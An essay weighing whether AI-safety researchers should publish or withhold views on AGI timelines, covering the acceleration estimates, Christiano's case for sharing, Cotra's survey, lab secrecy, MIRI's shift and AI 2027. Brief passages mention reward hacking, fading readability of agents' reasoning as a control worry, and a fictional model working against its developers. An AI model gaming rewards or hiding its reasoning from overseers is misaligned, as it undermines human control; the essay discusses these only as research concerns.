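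The critic's history of machine learning also supports both sides. He thought progress would have slowed immeasurably if knowledge of later advances had been restricted to the experts of 2012. This implies that secrecy can slow progress if a whole field adopts it. But safety researchers could not impose it on the companies, so they suffered the drawbacks of secrecy without getting most of the benefit.

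There is little evidence that people concerned about alignment fell behind. One researcher who built language-model tools recalled that some colleagues had seen systems like AgentGPT coming, while many people concerned about alignment were caught by surprise. AgentGPT, released in 2023, let a language model set itself a series of tasks and work through them. The researcher worried that secrecy would cause more surprises of this kind, but still thought it better on balance to keep existing policies for now. This is one person's impression, and people can also be surprised because they don't read what others have published.

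There is also evidence in the other direction. MacAskill remembered a couple of leading safety researchers arguing in 2017 that AGI might be five years away and that scaling was the way to get there. He thought their date was far too early but their view of the method was remarkably insightful. So some safety researchers were ahead of most of the AI field. The problem may have been that their insight reached too few of their own colleagues, which would be a failure of communication whether or not anybody had asked for secrecy.

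### Ways to share a belief without its reasons

The simplest compromise is to publish a probability and withhold the dangerous part of the argument. During the 2019 debate, one reader suggested that people give their full range of dates, estimate how much of it came from private technical views, and explain the rest. A forecaster might write that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, and that about half of this judgement depends on reasons too risky to share and the rest on past rates of progress. Ord's eight dates could have been published this way in 2017 without revealing any technical method.

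If a respected laboratory suddenly moves its forecast date ten years earlier, rivals may infer that it has discovered something, even if it gives no reasons. Readers also cannot correct errors in reasoning they cannot see, so they can only decide how far to trust the forecaster. The reader who made the suggestion recognised this and said that without public reasons, safety researchers were more likely to be wrong, wasted effort rederiving one another's arguments, found it harder to coordinate, and looked less credible to outsiders. The reader added that because AI is so hard to predict, most private theories are probably false, which makes publishing them less dangerous.

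A trusted intermediary can check some of what a number leaves out. In Taylor's version, Alice tells her secret to Carol, whom both Alice and Bob trust, and Carol tells Bob how dangerous the secret is. This works best for a specific question, such as whether Alice's reasons support her forecast. But Carol has to be competent to judge and independent of Alice, and each intermediary is another person who might leak the secret. Others in the debate doubted that the field had anyone everybody trusted. They noticed that people often earned such trust through private conversations, so outsiders could not check the intermediary either.

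The person who recalled the 2018 talk wished that people would more often publish hashes of beliefs they could not reveal. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to work backwards from the string or find a second text that matches it.

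A forecaster would use it as follows:

1. Write down the prediction and the reasons for it.
2. Add a long string of random characters, and keep the whole text private.
3. Calculate the hash and publish it somewhere with a reliable date.
4. Years later, publish the original text, including the random characters, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that it matches.

The random characters matter because predictions are easy to guess. Without them, a reader could calculate the hash of "AGI by 2030", "AGI by 2031" and so on until one matched.

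Hashes prevent people from rewriting an old prediction, but not from choosing which predictions to reveal. Someone could publish ten hashes for ten different years and later open only the correct one. Forecasters could prevent this only by promising to open every hash by a fixed date, which they may not want to do if the reasons could still be dangerous then. Nobody can look for mistakes in a hashed prediction until it is opened, either. If Ord had published a hash in 2017, readers in 2025 could have confirmed his figures without relying on his word, but for eight years a researcher choosing what to work on would have learned nothing from it.

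## What harm does talk of scaling do once laboratories publish it?

A forecaster who publishes only a hash is assuming that the readable version would do harm. For a statement such as "scaling works", a rough way to estimate the harm is to ask how much sooner AGI would arrive because one particular listener heard it:

acceleration = p × m × s

Here p is the chance that the statement changes the listener's plans, m is how many months sooner the listener acts than if it had learned the same thing some other way, and s is the listener's share of worldwide progress towards AGI.

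### The same essay in 2020 and today

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an essay in 2020 had a 2% chance of persuading a large, sceptical laboratory to build much bigger models. Suppose also that the laboratory accounted for 20% of progress and would otherwise have been persuaded 12 months later. The essay would then bring AGI forward by an average of 0.02 × 12 × 0.2 = 0.048 months, or about a day and a half. Twelve months is a high estimate, since Cottier estimated that GPT-3 itself sped up DeepMind and Google by only about six months.

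A norm covers everyone who might write such an essay, so the combined effect could be much larger than a day and a half. If 100 people wrote one, each with an independent 2% chance of persuading the laboratory, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded, and the expected acceleration would be about two months. Given numbers like these, the worry was reasonable in 2020.

The table repeats the calculation for today, again with invented numbers.

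| Listener | p | m | s | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical laboratory, 2020 | 2% | 12 months | 20% | 35 hours |
| The same laboratory, today | 2% | 0.1 months | 20% | 18 minutes |
| An unconvinced minister, today | 10% | 0.1 months | 1% | 4 minutes |

The term m falls sharply once the leading companies say that scaling works and sell products that demonstrate it, because anyone who misses the essay will hear the same thing within days. For the laboratory, p falls too, because it already believes that scaling works. p stays at 2% in the table to show that the fall in m is enough on its own.

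However, the minister may have heard about scaling many times without believing it, and might have ignored it for another year without this unusually clear essay. In that case m is again 12 months, and the acceleration is about nine hours. The formula's use of shares is also crude, because speeding up a laboratory that is far behind may change nothing, or may frighten the leading laboratory into moving faster.

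One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum had told people not to work on AI at all, because any impressive project might convince more people of the scaling hypothesis. After ChatGPT, the writer decided that the secret was out and that "cool AI projects" now seemed positive. The writer believed that Meta had not been convinced until ChatGPT, which is doubtful, since Meta had shared its own version of GPT-3 six months earlier. The writer still warned that a big technical advance would lose the world a lot of time. Once it is common knowledge that scaling works, repeating it does almost no harm, but a better training method can still be harmful.

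### Christiano's case for sharing

Even a tiny harm is a reason for silence if speaking achieves nothing, so the case for openness also needs an estimate of the benefit. Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center at the time, offered one in July 2023. The center's evaluations team tested whether AI models were becoming capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It had just described some of its work on GPT-4 and Claude, but had left out the transcripts and the design of the agents it tested, which were programs that called a language model repeatedly to plan and carry out a task in steps. Christiano thought the team should eventually share much more of this material.

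He expected several benefits. Developers who underestimate their own systems will take too few precautions. They might spend too little on security against theft, or wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments seem to respond to what AI can visibly do, and clear evidence makes reckless positions harder to defend. He believed that most of the risk over the next few years came from the chance that AI would take humanity by surprise, and guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

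As for the harm, he thought that published tests mostly inform outsiders, because people who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do. Many of those people were also pushing so hard that they were running short of chips and trained researchers, so each new enthusiast would add less than the one before. He also doubted that small inventions depended much on any one disclosure. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that having a model write out its reasoning helps. He added that the large accelerations people blamed on new recruits, publicity, products and ideas seemed to add up to far more than all the variation in the pace of progress.

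His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harms. He did not derive the figure, and it depends heavily on the guess that better understanding would cut the risk by tens of percent. If better understanding cut the risk by 2% instead of 20%, the benefits would at best equal the harms and could be only half as large.

### A day now for half a day later

Christiano also argued that slower progress later partly offsets some acceleration. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, easy improvements to agents would go unmade until somebody eventually made them all at once. Working on agents early uses up those improvements, which slows later progress. He guessed that each day gained now leads to a loss of half a day later, and was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days.

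He thought that a later day was worth about twice as much as an earlier one, because researchers will be able to study failures in systems much closer to the dangerous ones. If r is the number of days regained later for each day lost now, the net effect, measured in present days, is:

net = 2r − 1

At his central guess of r = 0.5, the world neither gains nor loses. At 0.2 it loses the equivalent of 0.6 of a day, and at 0.9 it gains the equivalent of 0.8 of a day. The acceleration could therefore be good or bad within the range of estimates he considered reasonable. If a later day is worth no more than an earlier one, the acceleration is a net loss for any r below 1.

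In a note, Christiano pointed out that r must average zero across all kinds of progress, since speeding up everything by a day brings AGI a day closer. He expected r to be above zero for neglected work and well below zero for making more and better chips. The argument is therefore a much weaker defence of talk about scaling than of talk about agents, because someone convinced by an essay that scaling works will mostly want chips. Buying up the existing supply gives a single boost, and the next has to wait for more production, so some of the time comes back. But money that builds new chip factories speeds up everything that follows.

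Others have claimed that all acceleration works like the factories. An early success attracts investors, students and suppliers, who keep speeding up progress after the first gain is over. If each day gained now brings another half-day gained later, r is −0.5 and the net loss is two days, twice the apparent loss. Christiano had heard this claim but had not seen anyone argue for it in detail, and he thought the previous ten years were evidence against it. He conceded that the question wasn't straightforward. Nobody has measured r, and doing so would be hard because it would require comparing the actual history of AI with one in which people invested earlier.

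One reader feared that companies would compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The team replied that it had published only how many agents completed each task, which made comparison similarly difficult. Another reader asked what would happen if the team accidentally built something much better than anything in public use. Christiano's estimate covered only small improvements that are hard to separate from test results, so a large improvement would need a separate decision.

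A third reader thought the most important question was whether somebody would have tried the same thing anyway. In 2023 a member of the public set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. Testing an agent like that under controlled conditions before the public can try it seems clearly useful, but building a more capable one than anybody would otherwise have built does not.

### How the premises about agents fared

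Christiano was particularly relaxed about speeding up agents because he expected them to be a fairly safe kind of AI, one that would work in steps people could understand and check. There is now evidence about several of his expectations.

He guessed that training agents directly on end results would improve them marginally at most. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected much more training of this kind and thought the resulting agents would be among the hardest to check. Habryka was closer to the truth. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason mainly from rewards for correct final answers. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a supply chain of companies building practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or Excel.

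Christiano did better with a related prediction, that the gap between a model's instant answers and its answers after written reasoning would keep growing. OpenAI's o1 became more accurate the longer it reasoned. But reinforcement learning produced much of that gain, so the result doesn't show that his guess about training on end results was right.

He also thought that agents might become as useful as people before there was serious "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. That prediction has not held up. In *Notes*, a collection of short pieces, the AI safety researcher Tan (2026) treats reward hacking as a familiar training problem and discusses how to stop it from corrupting a model's broader character.

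The evidence on whether people can still follow what agents are doing is more mixed. In September 2026, a commenter on *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* still counted faithful written reasoning among the grounds for optimism about control, but did not expect developers to keep it for long. Two months later, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that more than two dozen sources believed the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. These fears are about control in general and do not show that agents' reasoning has become unreadable, but they are hard to reconcile with the hope that agents would be easy to supervise.

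These results weaken the claim that speeding up agents is harmless, but they have little effect on the argument for understanding AI's abilities. A reader pointed out in 2023 that one could accept that argument while doubting everything Christiano wrote about agents. If agents are more dangerous than he expected, the public has more need to know what they can do, but speeding them up also does more harm.

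### What safety researchers told Open Philanthropy

Christiano had only guessed that most safety researchers agreed with him about sharing. That September, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked a number of them a similar question. She wanted to fund benchmarks, or standard tests, of what language model agents can do, along with other research on the real-world effects of language models. She told them she expected this work to shorten the time until superhuman AI. She thought the benefits were greater, and one she listed was convincing people of short timelines, if short timelines were correct, whereas the older norm had treated convincing people of this as the hazard.

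Cotra (2023) conducted *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* to check for the unilateralist's curse. She wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years, and tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people from MIRI. Thirty replied, including Nick Bostrom, who had helped to name the curse. Leaving aside other uses of the money and time, 11 thought the programme would be positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative and nobody was firmly negative. Their first reactions were more mixed, with 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn.

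Even if everyone who did not reply was opposed, the 25 in favour would still be a majority of the 47 recipients. How Cotra ran the survey is a bigger problem. She chose the recipients, had considerable influence over funding in their field, and opened her message by telling them that she wanted to launch the programme. The replies were not anonymous. A commenter thought an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra also disclosed that she was married to Christiano, and his evaluations team could not apply for the grants. The survey is good evidence that she was not defying her field, but it measured only opinions about acceleration.

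Nate Soares was one of the four who had no idea. He accepted that seeing what AI can do is probably necessary, but thought there was a good chance that tests would miss the real dangers and give people a false sense of security. He also saw no workable plan for what to do when a test revealed a dangerous ability. He would rather have put the effort into hard limits on capabilities. He could imagine tests helping to enforce them, but didn't expect people to use tests that way.

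Habryka leaned positive, depending on what the grants paid for. He thought spending $5 million to train advanced language models on a wide variety of games would be bad, but that projects that adjusted existing models for under $1 million were probably good on balance.

Open Philanthropy's rules excluded projects to build more capable agents, but a critic whose post Nonlinear released as a podcast alleged that the grants had paid for agents as well as tests. The critic cited OpenDevin, an open-source agent that writes software. One of the programme's staff had told applicants that building a benchmark often requires some work on a capable agent, though he expected most of the effort to go into measurement. OpenDevin was built around existing models, so it differed from the large training runs that worried Habryka most.

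*Capability evaluations are not on track*, published by Coefficient Giving (the funder's later name), bears on Soares's doubts. It reports that developers or testers had used several of the benchmarks on leading models before release. That use doesn't show that a bad result would have stopped a release, and according to the title, such tests were not yet ready for their expected role.

### What companies stopped publishing

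AI companies were already disclosing less while safety researchers debated what to share. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 left out the model's architecture and size, the hardware and computing power, the training method, and how OpenAI had assembled the training data. OpenAI said it would give further details to some outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

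"GPT-4 Technical Report" advertised scaling by announcing that OpenAI had predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth as much computing power. A rival could learn from this that large training runs had become predictable, but not how OpenAI had made them so.

According to a Financial Times story quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), Google DeepMind later imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One said they could not imagine the company today releasing the papers on the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. A former researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, thought DeepMind now cared more about products than about publishing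 results for the public good.

By the same formula, leaking a withheld method brings AGI forward by much more than a remark about scaling does. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a leaked technique has a 50% chance of changing how a rival trains its models, that the rival would otherwise have waited six months for the paper, and that the technique accounts for 20% of progress. The leak then brings AGI forward by 0.6 months, or about 18 days, compared with a day and a half for the 2020 essay and minutes for the same essay published today.

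This secrecy can also hide safety research. Tan suspects that the companies have alignment research they can never publish because it is too close to their secret training methods, and suggests this may be why Anthropic's account of how it shapes Claude's motivations was so sparse. He is an outsider, but his guess is plausible because the same stage of training affects both a model's skills and its character. Outside evaluators could fill part of the gap, though Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

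### Should outsiders discuss what models lack?

Outsiders mostly don't know the companies' methods, so they cannot leak them. But they can work out what current models are bad at and how somebody might fix it, and people still argue about whether the old norm should cover those ideas.

One forum writer who considered both sides argued in favor of open speculation that the leading companies have probably already thought of anything an outsider suggests, because they employ world-class researchers and have unpublished results well ahead of the public ones. The writer added that most outside theories are wrong and few people read them.

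The writer's main reply was that a theory which is wrong or ignored isn't worth posting, so an author should judge the risk by assuming that the theory is right and that people listen. Large organisations can pursue only so many ideas and are prone to groupthink, and the writer had heard that OpenAI paid a lot of attention to Twitter. A popular post could nudge researchers towards a problem they had neglected. A future model might also search the whole internet for overlooked ideas, including posts that no human noticed. People who think the companies misunderstand the dangers of AI presumably think that they themselves understand AI better in some respects, so they should expect some of their ideas for improving it to be better too.

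The advice to imagine being right ignores a large benefit of posting, that somebody may show the author to be wrong. In another discussion, a person who worked with language models professionally believed that about one breakthrough might close half the remaining distance to AGI. They had a specific research plan and were confident enough in it that they would have spent $20,000 of their own money on computing if they had thought AGI desirable. Instead they wrote down their predictions, stored them somewhere safe and declined to explain. A critic replied that others could refute the idea if they knew what it was, and that several leading companies were apparently already working on it.

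If the companies are working on it, a comment saves them almost no time. The professional was more worried about everybody else. Some improvements require ten times as much money at each step, and only a few companies can pay for them. Others may resemble the reasoning methods that university groups have added to existing models for under $5,000 in computing. Publishing a recipe that cheap could let anyone with a downloadable model give it a dangerous ability. Each reader contributes little to world progress, but there may be thousands of readers, and no regulator could watch them all. This is a good reason to withhold a cheap, detailed recipe, but a poor one to withhold the opinion that models have a particular weakness.

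Many people already express such opinions in public. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, companies would not need to train them in individual skills beforehand, and that if they weren't, AGI was not imminent. Patel's podcast is widely followed, so another person who says that models need to learn on the job adds very little. The harm also depends on who is speaking. A participant in another discussion thought that someone had probably already proposed whatever design change AI needs next, and that hardly anyone had listened. A stranger who names the right idea therefore does little harm, but a keynote speaker, a funder or somebody who releases working code could do much more.

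Ruthenis proposed in 2023 to keep quiet about ideas that others consider dangerous, and faced the question again in September 2026. By then Ruthenis had come to think that current methods would not lead to an AI able to kill everyone, even if AI took over the research. In Ruthenis's view, models needed far more data than people do, and reinforcement learning worked only where a program could easily check the answer. Ruthenis accepted that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but thought it had done so by combining known techniques.

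Ruthenis gave two reasons for possibly not publishing a post that doubted AI companies were on the right track. The first was that companies persuaded by it might start looking for new ideas. The second was that if the public believed disaster was near, governments might pass drastic regulation that they would not pass later. The first reason is an ordinary information hazard. The second is harder to defend, because withholding the post would leave the public with a belief that Ruthenis considers false, and regulators who discovered this would have less reason to trust the next warning. Ruthenis decided to "err on the side of candor".

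Several respondents disputed the conclusion. One doubted that an AI would need any new concepts to cause human extinction. Another expected developers to explore beyond today's methods with help from language models, regardless of what anyone wrote. If so, Ruthenis's silence would have delayed them very little.

One reply also shows how hard it is to describe a weakness without helping to fix it. It proposed removing everything about general relativity from a model's training data, giving the trained model a single textbook on the subject, and then setting it research tasks that a competent graduate student could manage. This would fairly test whether a model can learn a deep subject as a person does, and safety researchers would want to know the result. But a developer could also adopt the test as a training target. Outsiders would find it hard to run the test properly, because it requires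 control over all the model's training data, and companies do not give outsiders that control for their best models.

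## Why did safety advocates start saying openly that AGI is near?

By the time Ruthenis decided to speak openly in 2026, many of the best-known safety advocates had been saying for more than three years that AGI might be close. Most of them started, or became much more vocal, in 2023. There are three plausible explanations. ChatGPT may have made secrecy pointless, because anyone could now see what large models did. Advocates may have lost hope that researchers would learn to control AGI in time, so that persuading people to stop building it seemed better. Or they may have come to expect AGI so soon that they thought they had little to lose by speaking.

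### Karnofsky's advice on what to say

Holden Karnofsky argued in a 2021 blog series that AI might make this the most important century in history. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, he published *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* on his blog, Cold Takes. He asked readers to help explain the risks, but warned that some true messages could do harm if people heard nothing else.

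He imagined someone who wants a friend to worry about AI. This person plans to explain that AI could soon be very powerful, and then that building it carelessly could be disastrous. The point about power has to come first, because the friend won't care about carelessness until they believe AI could be powerful. But that point is also much easier to understand, so the friend accepts it, misses the warning about carelessness, and rushes to make sure that the right people or countries build powerful AI first.

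Karnofsky called the friend's view the "competition frame" and contrasted it with the "caution frame", in which a race could leave everybody worse off, including the winner. He wrote that he had seen this story play out in several significant cases, which he felt he shouldn't name. He worried most about national security officials, whose culture he thought was obsessed with staying ahead of other countries.

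He therefore had mixed feelings about telling people only that powerful AI matters and may be near. He felt the same about vague warnings of danger, partly because calling AI dangerous implies that it is powerful. People who don't understand the danger may also think the problem is solved once models behave better. He preferred to explain how AI could turn on the people who build it, which gives them a reason to slow down.

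Holden Karnofsky's 2021 series "The Most Important Century" argued that world-changing AI might be near, and a footnote described how he had tried to limit the risk of saying so. He expected the word "century" to excite the people he wanted to reach more than the people he worried about. He discussed misaligned AI (AI with dangerous goals of its own) in two pieces before he said anything about dates. He accepted invitations to podcasts but didn't seek them out. These precautions work for people who read the series in order, but someone can undo them by repeating only the date.

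Karnofsky also disagreed with the objection that raising awareness had already done more harm than good by attracting investment in AI. He thought that without those efforts, the world might have had more time, but almost nobody would have been aware of the danger or working on it.

### Did earlier warnings help to start the laboratories?

The objection rests mainly on how DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic began. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) and met one of DeepMind's founders at an institute event. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee who became a major donor to AI safety, was also an early investor in DeepMind. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding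 when few took the idea seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman had a motive to exaggerate, since Yudkowsky was one of his company's harshest critics. Documents from the time are better evidence. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That May he told Elon Musk, in an email later made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and OpenAI launched that December.

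The email was a pitch, and Altman may have chosen an argument he expected Musk to like, but it fits what both men were saying in public. It also shows what Karnofsky's advice misses. Even a complete explanation of the risk can encourage a race if the listener believes AI is unstoppable. The friend in Karnofsky's story joins the race because they never understood the danger, but Altman had read a long book about the danger and written about it himself. He proposed to build AI anyway because he thought nobody could prevent it and some builders would be better than others.

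Safety donors supplied money as well as ideas. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. OpenAI later said that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the grant was roughly a fifth of the total. That was a lot for a young organisation, but Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, a year before GPT-3. Safety donors more clearly helped Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the company received early investment from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy. But Anthropic's founders had run some of OpenAI's most important research and could probably have found other investors.

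People could also come to believe in AGI without hearing a warning. DeepMind's Shane Legg has traced his forecast of AGI around 2028 to a book by Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who looked forward to AGI. Ilya Sutskever was already a leading neural network researcher when he helped found OpenAI.

A norm against public statements would not have prevented much of this either. Thiel met DeepMind's founder in person, and Altman approached Musk by private email. One participant in a later forum discussion recalled talking to people privately about AI instead of posting publicly, and was glad at least not to have helped OpenAI happen. But some of the laboratories found their backers through private contacts. Bostrom's book was public, but he did not claim in it that AGI was near. The history therefore gives good evidence that warnings about AGI's power helped to start OpenAI and that safety donors helped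 to pay for all three laboratories, but much less evidence about the effect of publishing short timelines.

### Conjecture's "AGI in sight"

In February 2023 two Conjecture employees published an essay, "AGI in sight", on LessWrong. They thought there was a significant probability of AGI in less than five years, and said they could not think of any remaining obstacle that would last more than six months once somebody tried to remove it. They were writing mainly for other people who worried about AI, who they said were reliably surprised to hear this in conversation.

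The essay's writers published their conclusion but kept part of the old norm by asking readers who believed that a major obstacle remained not to say what it was. Readers could still say in the comments that one existed. One, who had worked in AI on and off since 1979, replied that there was at least one obstacle, but identified it as the "agency overhang" only after someone else had published a long post about it. Another reader bet that asking ten authors from leading machine learning conferences would produce more than ten well-defined obstacles, and worried that people would mistake the essay's view for a common one in the field. Readers could not test the essay's boldest claim, that no major obstacle remained, because the people who disputed it were withholding their counterexamples at the writers' request.

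The essay's writers were not very worried about starting a race, because they thought the leading companies were already in one. To put pressure on those companies, they urged readers to ask people at AI laboratories whether they thought racing towards AGI was right and what plan they had for controlling it, and to share the answers. They argued that silence helps anyone who privately tells different people different things. This is a good argument for openness about plans and beliefs, and such openness doesn't require anyone to reveal a technical method. The writers warned readers of their own bias, since Conjecture could be seen as a competitor of the companies they criticised.

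### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories described an out-of-control race but gave no date for AGI. Demis Hassabis refused to sign. He argued that chips and data centres would keep improving during a pause, so many more people could join the race when it ended, whereas the few leaders of 2023 at least knew one another. Yudkowsky also refused, but because he thought only a government ban on frontier development would be enough.

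No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. Musk signed it in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. He feared AGI but still wanted to build it, as he had in 2015.

In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. By Karnofsky's standard this was a risky message, because it didn't explain how AI might cause extinction. But the leading developers could hardly have learned anything new from it, since their own chief executives had signed it. The statement had more effect on the norm, because a safety researcher who had kept quiet about extinction for fear of giving companies ideas could now see that the companies were discussing it in public.

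### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI, which had made most of its research private in 2018, decided during 2023 to put policy and public communication ahead of research, and explained the decision in January 2024. It also disclosed a poll of most of its researchers from the previous autumn. Most expected AGI in under ten years. The median forecast was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, partly because one person expected it to take 52.

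The 2018 rule had never stopped MIRI's staff from discussing timelines, but they had mostly addressed people who might do technical research. MIRI now wanted to reach policymakers and the people who influence them, including AI researchers.

MIRI paired its forecast with the claim that rushing ahead would very likely cause human extinction, no matter who did it, and with a call for an international agreement to stop. This directly answered the reasoning in Altman's email. If nobody knows how to control AGI, being more responsible than Google doesn't help. And if governments can stop everyone, a responsible company has less reason to go first. This answer persuades only people who think such an agreement is possible, and MIRI thought its own policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed.

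MIRI said it changed mainly because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hopeful about communication. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time* had been the magazine's most visited page for a week, and MIRI thought that many non-specialists had reacted sensibly. One MIRI researcher dissented, believing that the organization should keep a substantial focus on research and that technical arguments would do more to influence decision-makers at the laboratories than philosophical arguments addressed to the public.

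### Which explanation fits best?

MIRI's loss of hope in technical solutions explains why it turned to public communication better than it explains when. MIRI had given up on its main research programme in 2020, and in late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI's failures gave it a reason to look for another plan, but it did not make public communication a priority until 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had created an audience.

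Some people gave as their reason that ChatGPT had made secrecy pointless, such as the Effective Altruism Forum writer who decided after its release that the secret of scaling was out. But neither MIRI nor Conjecture relied mainly on that reason, and Karnofsky still thought in January 2023 that a bare claim about imminent AI could do harm. For these advocates, ChatGPT seems to have mattered more because people would now listen.

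Short timelines limit some of the possible harms of saying that AGI is near, but not all of them. If AGI is three years away, a student who changes fields after reading a forecast may finish a doctorate too late to affect it, and a new chip factory may also open too late. But an investor can give a laboratory money within weeks. Lost time also matters more when less of it remains, as people had noted in the 2020 debate about GPT-3. Short timelines do make waiting riskier, because someone who plans to speak once the evidence is overwhelming may find that nobody has time to act on it.

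### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays about 165 pages long. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He estimated that the computing power used for training and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing roughly threefold a year. Together they would give about a tenfold gain each year and 10,000-fold over four years. He expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents that could work on their own.

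Unlike Karnofsky, Aschenbrenner accepted much of the competition frame. He thought the United States had to stay ahead of China, and that its government would end up running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also thought a comfortable lead would give the project time to be careful. He spoke openly about how near AGI was, but wanted laboratories to guard their algorithms much more closely against spies. Conjecture and Anthropic had also separated talk of timelines from technical methods, but Aschenbrenner's aim was to keep the methods from a rival country.

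He then started an investment firm named after the essays. His forecast may have been sincere, but anyone who persuades investors that AGI is near while holding shares in AI-related companies stands to gain. He was telling officials and investors, the people most able to speed up AI development, that AGI was close and that their country had to win. Nobody has shown how much this changed any developer's plans. By 2024 the leading companies already believed most of what he said about scaling.

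### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might automate its own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In September 2027, OpenBrain's leaders learn that their best model may be working against them, while a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which OpenBrain keeps going and humanity loses control, and a "slowdown" ending, in which humans stay in control.

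Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their forecasting models along with a date, and named techniques that might produce the jump in ability. One was "neuralese", in which a model carries its reasoning forward as internal numbers instead of written words. In the 2019 debate, a MIRI employee had defended secrecy by arguing that explaining why AGI might be near could lead a reader to combine two existing technologies. Kokotajlo and his colleagues evidently thought this risk was worth taking, and researchers at Meta had already published a version of neuralese.

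The AI Futures Project hoped its AI 2027 scenario would start a broad conversation, and argued that concrete predictions would let people check years later who had been right. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he hoped it would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible". Within a few weeks, the site had almost a million visitors and members of the team had given a talk at OpenAI, according to *AI 2027*, the group's round-up of reactions.

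*AI 2027* dealt with the risk of a race by showing the leading company lose everything by racing. Its writers also insisted that it was a prediction, not a recommendation, and denied that they wanted it to be self-fulfilling. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, was unconvinced, and called the attempt to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive" in a post quoted in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Huang thought that the writers made frightening outcomes seem unavoidable and made it hard to see where people could still act.

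The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* partly answers Huang's worry, because it depends on a decision that people make. But a reviewer in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, who recommended the scenario widely, thought that only the race ending was realistic and that the slowdown ending contained wildly optimistic miracles. Huang's worry deserves weight because of how OpenAI began. Altman's case for building AI in 2015 started from the belief that nobody could stop it, and a vivid story about an unstoppable race may leave some readers with the same belief.

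### The dispute over the title

In late 2025 Yudkowsky said that choosing the title "AI 2027" had sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains, at the expense of more cooperative people. He had not complained earlier because he did not think complaining would have any effect.

Kokotajlo was surprised, and said the team would probably have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had objected before publication. When they voted on the name, Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Looking back, he thought only the third would have been better. Oliver Habryka pointed out that even this option had come with a web address that included the year.

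Habryka also argued that people who believe AGI is so close should say so loudly, so that others can take the problem seriously and the forecasters can be corrected if they are wrong. This is almost the opposite of the norm in 2018, when advisers close to Open Philanthropy had asked for confidentiality about their interest in short timelines. Another participant thought the exact year in the title hardly mattered, because nobody would mock it if AI was obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, and "AI 2029" would have fared no better if it wasn't.

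Part of the trouble was that 2027 was the writers' most likely single year, while their median dates were somewhat later. These can differ when many things might cause a delay. In an example from the AI Futures Project, a market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. Each is unlikely, so a story made from the most likely events leaves all of them out. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is:

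1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

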